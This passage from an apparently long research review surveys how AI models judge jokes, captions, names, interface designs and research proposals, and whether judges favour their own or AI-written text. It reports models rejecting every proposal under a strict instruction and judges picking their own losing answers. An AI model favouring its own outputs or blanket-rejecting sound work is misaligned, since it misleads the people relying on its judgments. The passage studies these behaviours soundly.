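| Popular answer to another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

People placed the AI answers below the average human ones, but GPT-4.1 and Claude placed them above the best human ones. Gemini gave everything except the serious answers scores between 3.16 and 3.36, so it barely distinguished good jokes from bad.

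The human ratings were not arbitrary. The raters put the three human answers in the same order as the website voters had, with wide gaps between them. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the raters' average scores would match the voters' order in about 80% of pairs. The models' accuracy at recovering that order was between 51% and 54%. Given how close their average scores are, this figure must refer to pairs, for which guessing would get 50%. (A single rater would do less well than this average of four.)

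Across all the answers, the models' rankings correlated weakly with the human rankings, at between 0.17 and 0.27. Some of this agreement must come from the serious answers, which every judge recognised as unfunny. Among the most popular human answers, GPT-4.1's correlation with the human rankings was 0.03.

The oddest case is the popular answers taken from other prompts. Human raters thought they made no sense and gave them 0.94 for relevance, while GPT-4.1 gave them 2.62. Far-fetched answers are part of the game, so a model judging jokes may invent a connection where readers see none. Sakabe and colleagues also found that people's scores for funniness correlated most closely with their scores for empathy, meaning how relatable an answer was, whereas the models' correlated most closely with novelty. The models may therefore rate an answer to the wrong prompt as funnier because it is novel.

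On average, all three judges put the three levels of human answer in the right order and ranked the AI writers as people did, with Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude last. But they misjudged how the human answers compared with the AI ones and, as with stories, averaging did not remove this shared bias.

### Cartoon captions and the taste of a crowd

Each week the *New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers submit several thousand captions and vote on them. The votes produce a full ranking, which makes the contest one of the best sources of data on humour. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds two tests from it. In the easier test, a judge compares a caption from the top ten with one ranked around 1,000th, and in the harder test, a caption ranked in the thirties with one ranked just above 300th.

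Five experts, including cartoonists and editors, took a shorter version covering 50 cartoons. The models read a description of each cartoon, while the experts saw the drawing.

| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 54.0% |
| o1 | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.4% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5% | 56.0% |
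| o3 | 67.0% | 55.9% |
| Average expert | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Majority of five experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o trained on the crowd's votes | 84.7% | 63.0% |

The first seven rows are ordered roughly from oldest model to newest, and the scores do not rise. These judges had no special training, but they were given five worked examples, a persona and another model's explanations of the captions. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to develop much of this help, which may have favoured that model. The newest models in the table date from spring 2025, so the flat trend may not have continued.

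The experiments also indicate that the models could usually work out, or be told, why a caption was meant to be funny, but could not reliably predict which jokes this audience preferred. About a quarter of the machine-written cartoon descriptions contained errors, such as mistaking a snake for a turtle, and correcting them raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations by o1-preview, a model built for reasoning, raised it to 76%. An expert judged that more than 85% of those explanations captured the joke.

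Telling GPT-4o to judge as the magazine's readers would did not raise its score. It scored 71.3%, slightly less than the 73.5% it scored with no persona on a smaller set of pairs. Training it on 5,580 pairs from other cartoons, together with the explanations, raised its score to 84.7%. This appears to match expert performance, but the experts' majority verdict was tested on 50 cartoons, so its score has a margin of error of about ten points.

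"Expert performance" here means predicting a crowd's preferences. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) tested another expert, a captionist, on the same kind of material. The captionist made no mistakes on questions built from the contest's finalists, but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of the easier pairs and 40% of the harder ones. The paper attributes this to experts valuing originality and craft, while the crowd prefers jokes that more people can follow. One person's results can't establish that, and the five experts in the earlier study agreed with the crowd much more often. Still, a judge trained on votes learns the voters' taste, so an editor who wants something less obvious may find its choices poor.

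### When people barely agree

Human agreement can fall almost to chance when two competent jokes about the same headline are much closer in popularity than captions ranked 1st and 1,000th. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) collected votes on 60 such pairs while testing a small joke-writing model. Their three evaluators, all master's students in computer science or AI, chose the same joke in 31.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen at random.

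With three voters and two options, at least two voters always agree. The average agreement between two of them is therefore

0.317 + 0.683 × 1/3 ≈ 0.54

The model judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with the majority on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%) and with individual votes 52.4% of the time. Ajayi and Mitra describe the 58.3% as well above chance, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about 12 points, and random guessing could easily have scored as high. A low score was almost unavoidable, though. If the evaluators shared a taste and made independent errors, their rate of agreement implies that even a perfect judge would have matched the majority only about 72% of the time.

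A second study by the same researchers, *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), reports a more favourable comparison. Three people and two model judges compared 90 pairs of jokes written by nine models. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.42 among the people and 0.43 when the Llama judge was added. By this measure, the Llama judge agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other, which would make it a good substitute for another human reader.

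The way they calculated alpha undermines this conclusion. Alpha compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The labels in this calculation were the names of the winning models, not "first joke" and "second joke". With nine names that win about equally often, two labels drawn at random differ 8/9 of the time. But each pair of jokes has only two possible winners, so two people tossing coins disagree just half the time. Their alpha would be

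1 − 0.5 / (8/9) ≈ 0.44

Coin tossing would thus produce an alpha as high as the one reported. With the labels "first" and "second", D_e would be about 0.5 and the coin tossers' alpha would be about zero, as it should be. The first study supports this explanation, because it also reports an alpha of 0.41 on pairs where two evaluators agreed only about 54% of the time. The judge may well have agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other, but only because neither agreement was much better than chance.

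*HumorRank* gives more detail on how judges fail when they give scores. In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B rated about 12,000 jokes on four qualities, and a formula turned the ratings into a score out of 100. Of the jokes, 88.5% scored exactly 70. For nearly a third of the headlines, every joke received the same score. A scale from 1 to 20 did little better, with 83% of scores between 13 and 16.

### A selector trained on an audience

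Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, discuss a competition in which systems wrote jokes to order, for example about a given headline. They argue that current models easily produce plausible candidates, and that the main difficulty is knowing which one an audience will find funniest. On this view, improving the selector should be the quickest way to get better jokes.

Their system used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to generate 50 candidates for each prompt, then removed near-duplicates and any that broke the rules. To choose among the rest, they first had a model describe how the jokes in many pairs differed, and condensed the descriptions into 17 features, such as a clear punchline, exaggeration and dark humour. A language model then compared two candidates on each feature, and a simple statistical model, fitted to people's past choices, weighted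 the features.

The language model therefore only had to report which joke had more wordplay or fewer words, not which was funnier. The judgment of what was funny came from human votes. Tikhonov and Ivanov tested this selector on three sets of human preferences and compared it with a model that was asked directly which joke was better.

| Source of the human preferences | Trained selector | Model asked "which joke is better?" |
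|---|---|---|
| Votes on Reddit | 83% | 41% |
| Paid raters | 64% | 32% |
| Visitors to a joke-comparison website | 77% | 37% |

The gap between the columns is 32 to 42 points, but it exaggerates the selector's gain because the scores in the second column are well below the 50% expected from guessing. The selector beat guessing by 14 to 33 points. On the paid raters' pairs, reversing the model's verdicts would apparently have scored 68%, better than the trained selector. Either the model tended to prefer the options the raters rejected, or the scoring counted ties or unusable replies as errors. Tikhonov and Ivanov do not explain the low scores.

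The selector also learned its audience's taste more than a general sense of humour. A selector trained on Reddit votes scored 52% on the paid raters' choices and 51% on the website visitors', which is no better than guessing. The one Tikhonov and Ivanov used, trained on the website visitors' choices, did better, scoring 61% on both the Reddit votes and the paid raters' choices. The competition's judges were also a new audience for it, so its accuracy in the competition was probably closer to 61% than to 77%.

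The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. These strong results can't be credited to the selector, because Tikhonov and Ivanov did not enter a randomly chosen candidate from the same pool, the comparison that would measure what selection added. Three leading models wrote the varied pool, so a candidate from it might have done well however it was chosen. The Oogiri results also suggest that selection is not the only bottleneck, since people found the models' ordinary answers less funny than an average player's.

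### What sways a choice between names

Names are short, so researchers can list many of the traits that might influence a judge. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two common American first names, two invented city names or two random numbers. The title refers to a well-known psychology finding that people associate the made-up word "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. Each model compared 200 pairs of each kind, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question.

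The table shows how often a first name with a given trait beat one with less of it or none. The ranges cover Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B.

| Trait of the name | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| More common among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% |
| Starts with a vowel | 60–76% |
| Larger share of vowels | 54–66% |
| Larger share of soft, "bouba" sounds | 53–62% |
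| More common among babies born in 1960 | 34–42% |
| Appears first in the question | 51–82% |

The traits overlap (Emma is fashionable and also starts with a vowel), so the shares don't isolate the effect of each trait. The models' preferences were still consistent, even when there was no reason to prefer either option. Given two random numbers, they chose the larger one 70 to 79% of the time.

Position affected Claude Haiku 4.5 most, which chose the first-listed name in 82% of comparisons. Order barely affected GPT-5 Mini's choices between first names, but it chose the first-listed city only 39% of the time. The wording of the question mattered too. When asked which name it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically, which is a reasonable reading of the question but wouldn't help someone who wanted a recommendation. Other wordings changed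 the results for no apparent reason.

The city names are a small case of a model choosing among its own ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash had invented them in themed runs, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. When it later compared the names, it consistently favoured those from mythology and the computer game *The Sims 4* over those based on medieval trades and chess strategy. If someone asked it for 200 names and then for the best one, its choice would partly reflect which themes it favours.

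Blumer and colleagues did not ask people to choose between the same names, so the study shows what influences the models' choices but not how often they choose badly. The figures for babies born in 2020 come closest to a human standard, because they record what American parents had recently chosen. The models picked the name that was more popular in those figures in 65 to 75% of comparisons. But popularity is only a rough guide to taste, since many parents avoid common names. The result also can't be applied to brand or product names, which have to appeal to customers and stand apart from competitors' names.

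### Whether a design looks good and whether it works

Designers judge an app's screen on both looks and usability, and most studies that ask for an overall preference mix the two. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers each compared the same 600 pairs of mobile screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the screens and were later tested as judges of them.

Two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25. The table shows how often various judges matched an individual designer, averaged over all 20 designers.

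| Judge | Agreement with a designer |
|---|---|
| Another designer | 62.4% |
| UIClip, trained on that designer's own choices | 60.2% |
| GPT-5, shown eight of that designer's choices | 58.9% |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 57.7% |
| UIClip, trained on all 20 designers' choices | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, zero-shot | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 53.7% |

(UIClip is a small model built to assess screen designs.) GPT-5's score was far from perfect, but it was less than five points below that of another professional. The earlier calculation for imperfect raters gives a wider gap. If the designers shared a taste and erred independently, each would match that taste on about 75% of pairs, and GPT-5 would match it on about 65%. The models were tested on only 120 different pairs, so their scores have a margin of error of four to five points. GPT-5 did better than guessing, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may not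 have.

The assumption that the designers share one taste is doubtful here. When 13 of them explained their choices on the most divisive pairs, they described different preferences for dark or light screens, dense or sparse layouts, and decorative pictures or plain text. Training results also suggest that differences in taste explain the disagreement better than careless slips do. UIClip predicted a designer's preferences better after training on 360 of that designer's choices than after training on 20 times as many from the whole group. The difference is under three points, but if the designers had shared one taste and differed only through error, the larger set should have produced better predictions.

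How much the designers agreed depended on what a screen was for. Two designers agreed 72% of the time on forms, where a clear layout and an obvious next step matter most, but only 54 to 57% of the time on login pages, camera screens and media players. Peng and colleagues found that when both versions were readable, designers often based their choice on which one looked more modern. These results are consistent with people agreeing more about usability than about looks, although login pages and forms differ in other ways too.

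*Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* suggests that people's judgments of beauty depend on how they are asked. Eight experts scored images one at a time and also compared them directly. The rankings derived from an expert's scores matched that expert's direct comparisons poorly, and the experts agreed with each other more when they ranked images directly. A model judge that fails to reproduce people's beauty scores may therefore be failing at a task that people also do inconsistently.

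Questions about usability can have right answers. *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models on 2,000 questions about screenshots, covering matters such as consistency and whether a screen's functions are clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 65.5% correctly, and a model with only 4 billion parameters, trained for the task, answered 79.6% correctly. As with cartoon captions, training can correct many of the mistakes a larger general-purpose model makes. These percentages can't be compared with GPT-5's 57.7% on the designers' preferences, because answering a question about a screen is a different task from choosing between two screens.

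*MLLM as a UI Judge* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude and Llama could predict how ordinary people recruited online perceive 30 interfaces. The models came close to people's judgments on some qualities and diverged on others. A designer could use such a judge to narrow down early sketches on the qualities where it has proved reliable, and test the other qualities with users.

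Companies can also measure users' behaviour instead of asking for their opinions. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different users and counts how many in each group take some action, such as signing up. *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 pairs of interfaces from real A/B tests, so that a judge's choice could be checked against what large numbers of users did. The test results are close to an answer key, but they cover a narrower question than taste, since an uglier page may well win if its button is larger.

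## How well do models judge research proposals?

A researcher choosing between two projects can often pursue only one, and must choose before either has produced a result. A poor choice can waste months of work and a large computing budget. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained a model to write long-term research proposals. They point out that many of the central ideas can't be checked at the proposal stage, because the necessary experiments or data may not exist yet.

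Choosing a project is partly a matter of taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) recorded researchers discussing why they had scored the same proposals differently. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently. Experiments could show who was right about a technique, but not how much novelty should count. In another 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

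### How TASTE arrives at 92 pairs

TASTE tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Baig and colleagues built it because developers may want AI to do much of this research, and a person or an AI would then have to decide which projects to pursue.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have prompted these proposals. One question was what research would help if a system did well on tests of its defences but failed against new kinds of attack in real use. The researchers discarded weak questions and added some of their own, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then brainstormed about 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by models, reduced these to three per question.

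Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored these 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals. They first scored alone and reported whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers from different discussion pairs agreed about as often as if they had guessed, preferring the same proposal in 53% of comparisons before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, where it was 68%, up from 59% before. Each of those last two figures comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be luck rather than an effect of the discussions.

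Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Most pairs combined proposals written for different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that met these conditions, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

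To estimate how well people would do, they took a score for each proposal from a researcher in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. This matched the correct answer in 77% of the 85 pairs they could check. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. Both figures come from unusually clear cases. On the full set of proposals, a model that judged exactly like a typical researcher would have agreed with other researchers only about half the time.

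### Why the best score is hard to interpret

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of pairs. The lowest score was about 41%, and Baig and colleagues could distinguish only Fable 5 from guessing. Each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be between about 50% and 70%. Even the top of that range is below the human estimate, and correcting for errors in the labels would add only a few points.

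Picking the best of 19 scores also tends to overstate the top judge's ability. If 19 judges guessed independently on 92 pairs, the top one would score about 60% on average. But two other results suggest that Fable 5 had some real ability. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

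If Baig and colleagues calculated the 60% and the 69% in the same way, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the remaining 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Someone guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Models probably did poorly on these pairs because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question. The researchers and the models both had instructions not to focus on this, but the question still appeared to drive 42% of the models' verdicts on these pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from this bias, which a change of prompt can reduce, though 18 pairs are too few to measure the improvement well.

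Other errors were harder to fix. Reversing the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities moved most tended to score worst. Examples of researchers' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

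Critics of the study have objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them with a colleague, or ten minutes per proposal in total. The models' reasoning and answers averaged a few thousand words at most. TASTE also compares researchers who had discussed the proposals with models that judged alone, so it doesn't test whether discussion would help models too.

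The selection of proposals may also have made the test unusually hard for models. Every proposal came from Opus 4.6 and had passed several rounds of grading by the same model. This grading probably removed many of the weaknesses that a model could recognise and left those that models miss. Because all the proposals came from one model, TASTE is also a closer test of best-of-n than *InsightPro*, whose ideas came from six different systems.

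### Approving flawed research plans

Some faults in a proposal have little to do with taste. For example, if the data used to test a model also appear in its training data, the test is invalid, however interesting the question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such faults before anyone runs the experiment.

The researchers started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall quality. They kept papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and dropped those with middling scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, of which reviewers had scored 641 high and 458 low for soundness.

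Twelve models classified each proposal, first with an ordinary instruction and then with a strict one that told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table gives results for four of the models. Each "average" column gives the mean of the two percentages before it, and guessing would average 50%.

| Model | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans approved | Average | Flawed plans rejected (strict) | Sound plans approved (strict) | Average (strict) |
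|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 75% | 70% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 97% | 63% | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 98% | 59% | 76% | 60% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 99% | 51% | 39% | 76% | 58% |
| Mean of all 12 models | 26% | 92% | 59% | 80% | 36% | 58% |

With the ordinary instruction, the models approved 74% of the flawed plans. With the strict instruction, they approved only 20%, but they also rejected most of the sound plans. On average, the strict instruction made the models harsher but no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. It did improve Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it made GPT-5.4 reject every plan. Someone using a model to screen proposals would therefore need to test the instruction on that model.

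The labels make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The conference reviewers had read the finished papers, so they could give a plan a low score because of problems that appeared only in the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same material the models had seen. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, so these labels also contain errors, but the models were lenient even compared with people who had not seen the results.

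### Expert preference, reviewer scores and citations

The studies define a good proposal differently, so their scores can't be compared directly. An expert's preference reflects what an experienced person would pursue before seeing results, including that person's blind spots. A reviewer's score also reflects how well someone carried out the work. Citations show how much other researchers used the work, but they also depend on how popular the topic is. A study of a rare but serious danger could be valuable and still attract few citations.

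*TastyBench*, a small benchmark that Baig and colleagues cite, ranks 38 papers about training language models by how quickly they gained citations, then tests whether models can predict the ranking by comparing short summaries of the papers' ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. Gemini did better when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but these sections often hint at the results. No people took the test, so it can't show whether the models lack taste or the summaries contain too little information to predict citations.

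*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals, more than 90,000 in total, with papers researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell well short on concrete approaches. This comparison favours ideas that many people were about to have anyway, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly.

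Some developers replace the missing result with another model's opinion. Kargupta and colleagues rewarded their proposal-writing model for novelty, feasibility and relevance, as judged by GPT-4.1. For feasibility, they counted only the least feasible phase of each plan, since one impossible step can ruin a project. Their system raised predicted impact by up to 32 percentage points. This shows that it learned to write proposals that score well, but not whether the projects would succeed.

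Expert judgment can also fail that test. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language-technology researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel. For a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts then reviewed.

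Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many of these measures. The first reviewers had therefore overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones. The second scores are also imperfect, because a good idea can fail if the wrong researcher carries it out, but they are based on evidence that the first reviewers did not have.

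A model that scored 100% on TASTE would reproduce the researchers' mistakes along with their insights. Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, and if the researchers overrated them all by the same amount, that would not change which one they preferred in each pair. But they could still have preferred the wrong proposal in some pairs, and finding out would require carrying out both projects.

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

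Models do much better when the problem is fixed and they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose which experiments to run, and another AI system wrote the code and reported the results, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

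In that test, a model that starts with a bad experiment can see the result and try something else, but a model choosing between two proposals on paper has no results to correct it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than the ones a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

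## Do models favour their own work, or a style that all models share?

In many comparisons, one of the texts a model judges is its own. *Self-preference* means that a judge favours its own output more than the output's quality warrants. A judge could also favour the style of AI writing in general, whichever model produced it. A developer can avoid self-preference by using another model as the judge, but this won't remove a bias towards AI style if the other model shares it.

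### The early evidence

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models recognise and favour their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B each summarised 2,000 articles that already had summaries by people. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person and chose the better one. In a separate test, it tried to identify which summary was its own.

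GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. All three models tended to judge their own summaries as better, most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

The study had no human ratings of quality, so it checked whether the models' preferences were consistent with each other. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's in 60% of cases. If both judges are unbiased, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own in the other 40%, so the two rates should add up to 100%. For every pair of models, the rates added up to more than 100%.

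Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own summaries because they recognise them. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. Self-preference rose as recognition improved. This link may not be causal, since the training also made the models more confident in their pairwise verdicts, which could have raised both recognition and self-preference. In another test, the prompt named the author of each summary but swapped the names. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled with their own name. Swapping the names made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2.

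### When a model's own answer deserves to win

A model that writes better than its rivals should usually prefer its own work, so that preference alone does not show favouritism. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of three other models, used as a reference. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself. It chose its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of comparisons, while the reference models chose Qwen's in 54.5%. Llama chose its own answers in 50% of comparisons, 4.5 points more than the reference models did.

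The two self-preference rates add up to 102.3%. The consistency argument would have detected a bias in this pair, but not that it was Llama's. (These gaps are small for a test of 500 questions and could be due to chance.)

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as how often a judge picks its own answer minus how often that answer is truly better. They split it into two parts:

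bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is truly better. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and LSP (legitimate self-preference) is how often it picks its own answer when it is better. The first term measures how often the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second measures how often it wrongly rejects it.

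Take a judge with an Acc of 0.6, an ILSP of 0.5 and an LSP of 0.9. In 100 pairs, its answer is worse in 40, and it wrongly picks itself in 20 of those. Its answer is better in 60, and it wrongly picks the rival in 6 of those. Its bias is

0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14

It picks itself in 74 pairs but deserves to win only 60.

A judge with zero bias can still be inaccurate. If the ILSP were 0.3 and the LSP 0.8, both terms would be 0.12 and cancel out, but the judge would be wrong in 24 of the 100 pairs.

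A positive bias doesn't prove favouritism either. A judge that picks at random has an ILSP and an LSP of 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc, and it seems to favour itself whenever its answers deserve to win less than half the time. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured a bias of 41.7 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model whose answers were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the time, picking at random would have produced a bias of 42 points.

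To separate favouritism from guesswork, Roytburg and colleagues took the questions on which a judge's own answer had lost to a reference answer. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again. They counted as self-preference only the difference between how often the judge chose its own losing answer and how often it chose the other model's. The table shows the results for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on general instructions. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

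| Judge | Picked its own losing answer | Difference from other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest models picked losing answers about half the time, whether or not the answers were their own. The larger models made fewer such mistakes, but self-preference accounted for a larger share of them. This explains why Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models, while Roytburg and colleagues found more self-preference in them.

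Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. In the news-summary experiment, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 picked its own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' losing summaries. The control matches answers by whether they lost, not by how badly, so GPT-4's summaries may have been weaker than the ones that replaced them. Even so, the original finding looks much less secure.

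### Whose verdict counts as "truly better"

Stories have no answer key, so judging which one is better depends on somebody's preference. For the open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used the preferences of other models. The three models that labelled the general instructions agreed with people on 74% of the 100 pairs that Chen, Wang and colleagues checked. That is a respectable rate, but a panel of models can share a bias with the model it is checking.

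The choice of panel can change the measured bias a lot. In the worked example, the judge picked its own stories in 74 of 100 pairs but deserved to win 60, so its bias was 0.14. Suppose the figure of 60 came from a panel of models, but readers preferred the judge's stories in only 45 pairs. Measured against readers, the bias would be 0.29.

The formula also assumes that every pair has a winner. If 55% of readers prefer one story and 45% the other, a judge that picks the second agrees with a large minority. Researchers could still calculate the overall bias by setting Acc to the average share of readers who prefer the judge's own text, but they could not divide the judge's votes for itself into deserved and undeserved ones, because no vote would be simply right or wrong.

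### A taste that models share

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models wrote the AI descriptions. The same five then acted as shopping or research assistants and chose which of two items to recommend, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models saw each pair in both orders. People also chose between the human descriptions and those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

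| Author and type of text | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4, paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4, film summaries | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, paper abstracts | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, film summaries | 57% | 56% |

The product results are the most striking and the easiest to interpret. The models wrote those descriptions from a list of features taken from the human version, so the facts should have been much the same. For films, the models were given only the title and year, so the two summaries could differ in content as well as style. The human figures come from just 13 research assistants, six for each type of text, and Laurito and colleagues call them preliminary, but a gap of 53 points on products is too large to dismiss easily.

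The texts had no author labels, so the models may have favoured some quality that AI texts tend to have, such as predictable wording, rather than AI authorship itself. Yu (2025) makes this point in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the same journal.

Because the same five models wrote and judged, the data can also show whether each had a special preference for its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, arranged the results for each type of text in a table with five authors and five judges. Let y be the share of comparisons in which judge j chose author i's text over the human one. The analysis treats it as a sum:

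y = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + error

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is how much author i's texts appeal to all the judges, and b_j is how much judge j likes AI text in general. γ applies only when author and judge are the same model, and measures the extra preference for its own text. In a complete table, γ is the average of the five cells in which a model judged its own text minus the average of the other 20.

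For products, these averages were 0.788 and 0.775, a difference of 0.013. The difference was 0.054 for films and −0.010 for abstracts. Pooled across all three, it was 0.019, about two percentage points. To test whether this could be chance, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "the same model" for each author in all 120 possible ways, and 17 produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.14). In 4 of 15 cases, the judge that most favoured a model's texts was the model itself, compared with the 3 expected by chance.

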